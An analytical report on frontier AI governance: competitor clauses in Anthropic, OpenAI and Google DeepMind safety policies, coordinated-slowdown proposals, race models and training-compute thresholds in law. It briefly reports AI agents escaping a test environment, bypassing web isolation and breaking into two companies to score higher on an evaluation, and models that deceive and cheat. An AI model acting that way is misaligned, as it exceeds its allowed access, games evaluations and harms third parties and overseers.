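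Even if such a model was imminent, Anthropic would have needed clear evidence that OpenAI would not soon have one too. OpenAI caught up on the index within about a week. If Anthropic had judged its lead significant on 10 November, a duty to delay could have started that day and ended a week later, whether or not the company had its safety argument ready. Outside reviewers have 30 days just to comment on a risk report. Leads since GPT-4 have typically lasted about seven weeks, and even that would leave little time for new safeguards.

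Once the two companies were level, the matching clause became the relevant one. It would require strong evidence about the safeguards of OpenAI and any other developer about to build a highly capable model. OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models got around a control meant to isolate it from the web, which makes that requirement difficult to meet. Anthropic has not said publicly whether either clause applies.

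Some of Anthropic's duties don't depend on competitors. At the threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and pursue ambitious security research. Separately, it planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached a version of that goal covering its filters against chemical and biological weapons on 6 October, almost three months early.

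### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some of their duties depend on rivals, but their clauses work differently from Anthropic's.

| Document | Conduct elsewhere that matters | Effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards for that kind of risk | No meaningful increase in overall risk, a public acknowledgement, and safeguards that remain stronger than the rival's |
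| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 version | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind may not adopt some of its own | None specified |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first | OpenAI stops competing and helps that project | Terms agreed case by case |

OpenAI's framework has the clearest test. The company must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and announce any reduction, so outsiders can see when it uses the clause. But the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. Google DeepMind's wording is vaguer. It describes some protections as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them. Anthropic adopted similar reasoning a year later.

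Meta's first framework set risk thresholds that depended on rivals' models. It treated a model as a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could lower the risk Meta assigned to its own. Meta replaced that framework in April 2026.

OpenAI's charter promise is unusual because it would reduce competition rather than safeguards. The charter defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if it came close to building AGI, and gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

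Frequent lead changes make that promise hard to apply. In the two years to 9 November 2026, first place changed companies seven times, so the project that looks closest to AGI today may not look closest in two months. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and takes enough care. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, since it led the index for most of June to November and has the best safety grade from the Future of Life Institute. When Anthropic took its five-point lead in November, OpenAI released a competing model.

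### How one newcomer could loosen several policies

Suppose a new developer releases a highly capable open-weight model with weak safeguards. Anthropic's lead clause would not apply, because a competitor now has such a model. Its matching clause would not apply either, because that competitor can't show that the risk is contained. OpenAI could consider lowering its safeguards in the areas where the new model is dangerous. Google DeepMind could point out that the industry had not adopted similar protections, and none of the three established companies would have broken a promise.

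The effects could also last after the newcomer fell behind. If OpenAI had lowered its safeguards in the meantime, Anthropic would find it harder to conclude that all its close competitors were careful. If Anthropic still concluded that they were, it would have a lower standard to match.

Open-weight developers are the most likely to trigger this, because anyone can test their models. The US government found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 never refused to help build software attacks in its tests, which is the kind of evidence OpenAI's framework calls for. OpenAI's clause is also easier to trigger than Anthropic's because it applies at a lower capability level. OpenAI has treated its leading models, including GPT-5, as highly capable in biology since 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores seven points higher than GPT-5 on the index, but the index is a general measure, so Kimi K3 may not be as good at biology.

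The effect of Anthropic's clauses depends heavily on what "soon" means. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about 4.4 months behind the frontier at release. If "soon" means within six months, Moonshot might already count as a competitor that could stop Anthropic's stricter duties from applying. If it means within three months, only developers closer to the frontier would count.

Company policies and laws both limit the damage. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections don't depend on rivals. If Anthropic cited the newcomer to justify going ahead, it would have to compare both companies' safeguards in its next risk report, describe what it had done to encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and the Trust. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards above the newcomer's and explain the change publicly. Legal duties would still bind both companies even if a rival ignored its voluntary commitments.

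A company can also be more careful than its policy requires. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei presented these steps as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic (2026) had already clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate. The November pause is evidence that a leading company can manage at least a short pause alone, which weakens the case for having dropped the promise. But the pause was optional, so outsiders have no commitment to hold Anthropic to next time.

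### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. Their main worry is that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause invites scrutiny, and keeping it sends a credible warning. A report that calls the risk high and then justifies going ahead would have less effect than either. They were less troubled than some critics because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

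They still prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also accept that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could force a very costly response. The new policy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a leading company that declares a model highly capable could still be required to delay.

Whether Anthropic broke its word is more contested. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He also admits that it was easy to think the promise was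 binding. Both accounts fit the documents, since Anthropic put the commitment in its opening summary and the exception in a footnote.

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Meta dropped "Stop" from its framework six weeks after version 3.0 appeared. This fits that prediction, though there is no public evidence that Anthropic's change caused it. Google DeepMind had softened its promise to halt a year earlier, so Anthropic followed part of the industry and may also have influenced it.

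The complaint that Anthropic grades its own work has been partly addressed. The Trust can now demand an outside review, and METR reviewed part of the August risk report before Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but disagreed with how Anthropic had presented its pace of progress. However, Anthropic could redact METR's published findings, so readers still can't check much of the reasoning.

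The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, organised a harsher statement, dated 18 November 2026. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop unilateral pauses. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week. The supporters ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the number of signatures is little evidence of what they think Anthropic should do instead.

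Anthropic's own documents give some support to the accusation of racing. Eight days before the statement, the company said it expected AI to double the pace of progress. Constantin reports that Amodei defended the company's record in October by pointing to the delay in releasing Mythos and to its refusal to serve Chinese-controlled firms. In a fuller defence, an essay of 30 November, he argues that careful companies can raise standards across the industry, because recruits and customers choose them for their safety practices and rivals then copy those practices. He calls a general halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but thinks the field must slow down enough to handle the danger.

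Amodei also admits the main difficulty: this influence is strongest for a company in the lead, but leading speeds up everyone else. The evidence so far is mixed. Rivals copied Anthropic's framework, but several of them, like Anthropic itself, later weakened their pledges to pause.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That promise doesn't mention competitors, but it sets no threshold for reaching that conclusion and names no outside party to judge it. The company plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

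## Proposals for a coordinated slowdown

Under its competitor clauses, Anthropic alone judges whether its rivals are careful enough. In a coordinated slowdown, several developers or their governments would instead agree to delay more capable models together. The leading American laboratories came to support this during 2026, but by early December they had published no agreed terms.

### The statements of 2026

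On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a global way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It said it would expect to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Without verification, a developer might use the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret", according to the company, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not laboratories, should decide the pace of development.

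On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on an evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,386 later.

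Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* quotes an early count of 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google (about 2%). Senior researchers at Meta signed too. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX was missing, and his list of prominent signatories includes nobody from a Chinese developer.

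In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. By "pacing" he means giving developers time to make models safe, without halting training. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon expressed support. The word still covers very different plans, and Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

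### How much time Anthropic's delay bought

Amodei revealed in his second essay, on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

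The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities has a median of two to three days in the group's model, or 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is small because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better training methods during the delay. A run that starts in January can use whatever they find, so it should produce a better model than the same run started in November. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's transfer of researchers from capabilities to safety work, and it measures only lost time. The stated purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment, which six weeks could do even if dangerous capabilities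 arrived on almost the same date.

A waiting period slows progress more because it interferes with the research itself. Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested both lengths in the AI Futures Project's model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping the share of compute used for capabilities research would have an even larger effect.

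| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" (runaway progress driven by AI research) |

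All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they aren't independent of one another. They are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates. Gould and Bostock conclude that waiting periods alone would not provide the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. Even over six generations of models, it would add up to only 84 days.

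### A model of the race

The letter's signatories blame competitive pressure for the lack of restraint. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe that pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
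- The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team's payoff is *1 − e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be zero, and B could win with safety just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of almost 0.5. Letting A win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to B, so B would undercut A. If A cuts its safety to 0.6, B can win only with safety below 0.3. Letting A win is now worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B has no reason to compete, and A wins with a 40% risk of disaster.

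When the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, adding a third team with a capability of 0.7 shrinks A's lead from 0.3 to 0.1, which lowers A's safety from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises the risk from 40% to 80%. With only the original two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 70%.

The next table uses the paper's formulas to average over all possible capabilities, with a maximum capability of 1.5.

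| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0.0% | 33.3% | 29.6% |

Information raises risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble. Adding a team usually raises risk too. But if teams know only their own capability, the maximum capability is 5 and enmity is 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

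### What turnover does to the model

The median margin between successive leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index is under two points. If margins this size correspond to small leads in the race model, the leader will take few precautions. But the model describes one race with one winner, and several of its assumptions don't fit a field in which first place has changed hands 20 times.

A developer that loses first place can regain it in a few months, so it has less reason to risk everything on one model than a team in the paper does. Other differences make the real situation more dangerous. In the paper, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice a developer in fifth place can release a harmful model. The paper also assumes a fixed number of teams, so no newcomer can upset an agreement, and independent draws, which excludes distillation.

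The teams also choose their level of safety only once and cannot respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms without that restriction. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

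Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, keeping pace is more profitable for both only if racing carries at least a 10% annual risk of disaster. The firms count only their own lost profits, so the public would probably want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Even when restraint is better for both, a firm may hold back only if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable at low risk, only restraint at high risk, and either one in between.

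The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three-part pattern. Two players who always develop safely earn 59 points each, while a player who always develops unsafely against a safe one earns 121.6 if no disaster happens. Mutual safety is therefore stable only if the disaster risk is at least 1 − 59/121.6, or about 51%. Mutual unsafe development remains stable up to a risk of 92%, because a safe player facing an unsafe one earns only 5.4 points.

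Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information, finding that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in their model because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can hinder trust. Openness about unreleased models is therefore more likely to help than hurt an agreement that companies must keep over months.

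### Pausing after a dangerous test result

A slowdown also needs a rule for when it starts. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggested in 2023 that developers stop when one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models.
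3. Other developers learn of the result and stop work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

Companies would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. They cannot restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so participants would have to keep their frontier models closed. DeepSeek and Moonshot could join only if they stopped releasing the weights of their frontier models.

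The trigger for a coordinated pause is hard to set. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because stopping several companies is disruptive, but a threshold that is too high would miss the models the scheme is meant to catch. If the trigger had been OpenAI's 2025 decision to treat its leading models as highly capable in biology, the industry would have been halted more than a year ago. Alaga and Schuett leave open how similar another developer's model must be to the one that triggered the pause before that developer has to stop too.

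The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ in how they would treat a newcomer and how much legal risk they would create for the companies.

| Version | Why developers would pause | Does it bind a newcomer? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | No | Low if each company decides alone |
| Collective agreement | Promise to one another | Only if it joins | High |
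| Shared auditor | Contract with the auditor | Only if it hires the auditor | Lower, but still present |
| Law | Legal duty | Yes, within the country's reach | Low |

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. An agreement by the main AI companies to withhold better products could look like a cartel limiting supply, even if their motive was safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a defence by an engineers' society that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

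Alaga and Schuett think a third party could avoid some of these problems. A single auditor would test several companies' models and notify all its clients when a model failed, under a standard clause in each contract. Companies would not have to exchange sensitive information directly. But courts can treat parallel contracts with one intermediary as an agreement among competitors, so a shared auditor probably wouldn't remove the antitrust risk entirely. A law or an explicit exemption would be safer for the companies, and a law could also bind a newcomer that had no dealings with the others.

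OpenAI came close to the scheme's second step in July when it paused its own training. Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the breach had happened to it, which is the idea behind the third step, but no shared rule required companies to do so.

### How long an outsider would take to catch up

If the leaders stop and an outsider carries on at its old speed, it draws level after a time equal to its lag, or about four to seven months for the closest Chinese developers. The time changes if the outsider slows down or if the leaders have better models that they haven't released:

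time to draw level = (public lag + unreleased lead) / outsider's speed

Both lags are in months, and a speed of 1 means the outsider's old pace. The example below uses an unreleased lead of four months, which is how long Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview.

| Assumption | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider keeps its old speed | 4 months | 7 months |
| Outsider loses a quarter of its speed | 5.3 months | 9.3 months |
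| Outsider loses half its speed | 8 months | 14 months |
| Leaders have an unreleased lead of four months | 8 months | 11 months |
| Both of the last two | 16 months | 22 months |

If the leading developers slowed down, an outsider could slow down too, because its progress depends partly on their work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Nobody has measured this effect. It would probably be small at first, because an outsider could keep distilling the leaders' existing models until it matched them, and would lose that help only when it tried to overtake them. If the leaders also restricted access to their models, as Alaga and Schuett propose, the outsider would slow down sooner.

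During a pause, the leading companies could lose first place on the public index while still having better models in private. If their public models were four months ahead of outsiders' and their unreleased models another four months ahead, their real lead would last eight months, but an outsider would take first place on the index after four. The leading companies and their governments might then abandon the pause.

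The outsider's rate of progress also matters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 5.2 points behind the leader, and the company had been gaining 1.4 points a month, so it would have caught up in 3.7 months if the leaders had stopped that day. Z.ai was 10.5 points behind with GLM-5.2 and was gaining about 1.3 points a month, so it would have needed more than eight months.

Slowing down instead of stopping would give the leaders more time before an outsider caught up. If they continued at half speed while the outsider kept its old pace, a four-month gap would take eight months to close, compared with four under a full pause.

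The same calculation shows which developers a halt would need to include. On 15 August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic were within four months of the frontier. A four-month halt by those two would have ended before anyone else caught up, provided that no other developer had a stronger unreleased model or suddenly sped up. A six-month halt would also have needed Google, Alibaba and Moonshot, because they were less than six months behind. A seven-month halt would have needed eight developers, and a 12-month halt would have needed ten.

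### Whether a partial pause is worth having

The main argument against a partial pause is that whoever refuses to join could take the lead. After the July letter, the economist Christian Catalini questioned why China would hold back just because American laboratories did, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had warned in June that without global coordination, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up. Leicht adds that stopping and then restarting from a worse position would be a blunder.

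Lifland accepts part of this argument but draws a different conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, mainly as a step towards an international agreement. The pause is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious about a deal, which it would then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

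Supporters of a shorter slowdown answer that researchers can now use extra time well. Amodei considers the pause proposals of 2023 premature because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about how advanced systems fail. Current models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study those failures directly. If he is right, a few extra months would help safety research more now than in 2023, but only if developers spent them on safety, which a simple halt would not guarantee.

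*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, not a few months' lead in research. Parrack puts that advantage at nine to one, while the United Nations panel's figures imply five to one. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On those figures, the American laboratory could cut its research compute by about 70% and still keep up. Parrack also points out that failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so working more carefully might lose little time overall.

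Computing power protects the lead only if the leaders also secure their models. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil the models or steal their weights. Improving security is therefore one of the strongest reasons for a short pause, because it would make a longer pause less risky. Anthropic gave security as a reason for its own six-week delay.

Some critics doubt the laboratories' motives. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said that the signatories' companies "could just stop", and others suspect large developers of trying to keep out smaller ones. Anthropic's delay answers Sinofsky only in small part. The suspicion about keeping out smaller developers is harder to dismiss, because an agreement that froze every developer at its current level would lock in the leaders' advantage.

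### Checking compliance

Each company would have to know that the others were keeping their word. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each laboratory, with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. Evaluators can see unreleased models and internal research, which public benchmarks cannot measure.

The AI Futures Project wants audited accounts of how companies use their computing power. In Larsen and Dean's description, a developer would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and other uses, and publish the totals about every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures, and the company would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had classed as other uses. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%,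 while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

The line between capabilities and safety research is blurred, so companies have room to misreport. Larsen and Dean think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer reporting 15% could be using 21%. The greater weakness is computing power that the auditor doesn't know about. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could evade almost any limit by using this hidden compute for the forbidden work.

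Capability scores are a poor substitute for these audits. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with private benchmarks, to check whether compute limits are working. But Claude Fable 5's 90% interval on that index was 6.4 points wide, which is more than five months of progress at the frontier's usual rate. The index could show that a slowdown had failed over a year, but it could not detect a month of cheating by one company.

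### Finding and admitting newcomers

The audits don't cover any of a newcomer's computing power until it joins the slowdown. Public releases give some warning, as DeepSeek's R1-Lite did two months before R1, but a developer that uses its models only for its own research may never release one. Tracking chips and large training runs could reveal such a developer earlier.

The rules could also cover models based on their capability instead of naming companies. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period that would apply to a model once any version of it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. A developer that wrongly claimed a model was exempt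 would face a penalty.

This works well for a waiting period but would come too late for a full halt. The leaders' last approved model would stay the same during the halt, so an outsider would not be covered until it had overtaken them. A better rule would be to approach every developer whose lag is shorter than the planned halt, as well as any that are further behind but catching up quickly. Organisers should also allow for gaps between releases. Google was outside the seven-month frontier group for a month in the summer of 2026, but leaving it out of a pause would have been a mistake.

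A newcomer has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind. In the cooperative outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the trailing firm develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may stop and wait. An agreement could copy this by setting a ceiling on capability, so that newcomers could reach the leaders' level before they had to stop. The ceiling would weaken the objection that the agreement protects incumbents, but the leaders would lose their commercial advantage and more developers would have dangerous models.

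Chinese developers would need a reason to admit inspectors or accept a ceiling, and their government would have to allow it. Amodei welcomes the White House's plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. Either government could use the hotline to tell the other about a dangerous test result, but not to confirm that the other had stopped training.

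## Training-compute thresholds in law

Unlike a coordinated slowdown, a law can bind developers that never agreed to it, but lawmakers must first decide which developers to cover. The European Union, California and New York all rely mainly on training compute, and apply extra duties once a developer uses more than a set number of operations to train a model.

Developers know a model's training compute early, because a large run takes planning and a reserved supply of chips. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains that the EU therefore expects companies to know before a model is finished that it will cross the threshold. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test. A compute threshold also applies to any developer, whether or not the law names it, and exempts small ones. Compute doesn't measure a model's danger, but *Intolerable Risk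 Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the common first metric for choosing which models need closer evaluation.

### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it could do serious harm across the EU's market or society. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, sets out the procedure:

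1. The developer notifies the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.
2. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument, and publishes a list of the models that do pose such a risk.
4. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

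Developers of listed models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from intruders. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's basic rules unless their model poses systemic risk.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A €15 million fine would be roughly a sixth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million.

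*Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission can do this without a new law, but the European Parliament and member states have at least three months to object. The compute used to train frontier models has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate it would rise by half in three months.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026 the European Commission had still not committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU amended other parts of the Act that spring but kept 10^25, and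 the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the figure as "currently under review".

### Who signed the code of practice

The code of practice gives developers a detailed way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duties and convince the Commission by other means that it does.

| Position on the code | Developers |
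|---|---|
| Signed in full | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, IBM and 13 others |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and all other Chinese developers |

The list comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), Meta's Joel Kaplan objects that the code creates legal uncertainty and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed the chapter most relevant to dangerous capabilities but criticized the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed.

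The code's Safety and Security chapter covered four of the five developers in the frontier group in August 2025 and four of eight a year later. On the second date, the Seoul commitments covered one more developer than the chapter did, because Meta had signed them. The code has a stronger basis than the commitments, since the EU can fine a signatory that breaks the underlying law. But full compliance with the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer has met its duties. Only formal technical standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

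### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a threshold ten times the EU's and add a test of company size.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
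| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California, any developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. Developers that also pass the revenue test must publish a safety framework, which used to be voluntary, and the state can fine them for breaking it. Each company still writes its own framework, so it can avoid a strict duty by leaving it out.

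The higher threshold may miss models that lead the field. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 was trained with less than 7×10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold, yet GPT-5 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 61 days. If the estimate is right, California's law, which requires developers to publish a report on each frontier model, would not have required one for GPT-5 even if it had been in force.

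### How many models the thresholds will cover

When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, only four well-known models exceeded it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how that number would grow:

1. They project the total compute used for AI, which grows by a median of 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4) and the past growth of training compute (6.3), with three times as much weight on the forecast.
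2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other work.
3. They divide the training compute among model sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest get about 90%, and those in the next tenfold band get about 9%.
4. They draw models at random from each band until they have used up its compute, and run the whole simulation 1,000 times.

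The table gives the median of those runs, with the 90% interval in brackets. The first two columns count all models released by the end of the year, and the last counts only that year's releases.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
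| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A fixed threshold covers more new models each year than the year before, while the number near the largest training run hardly changes.

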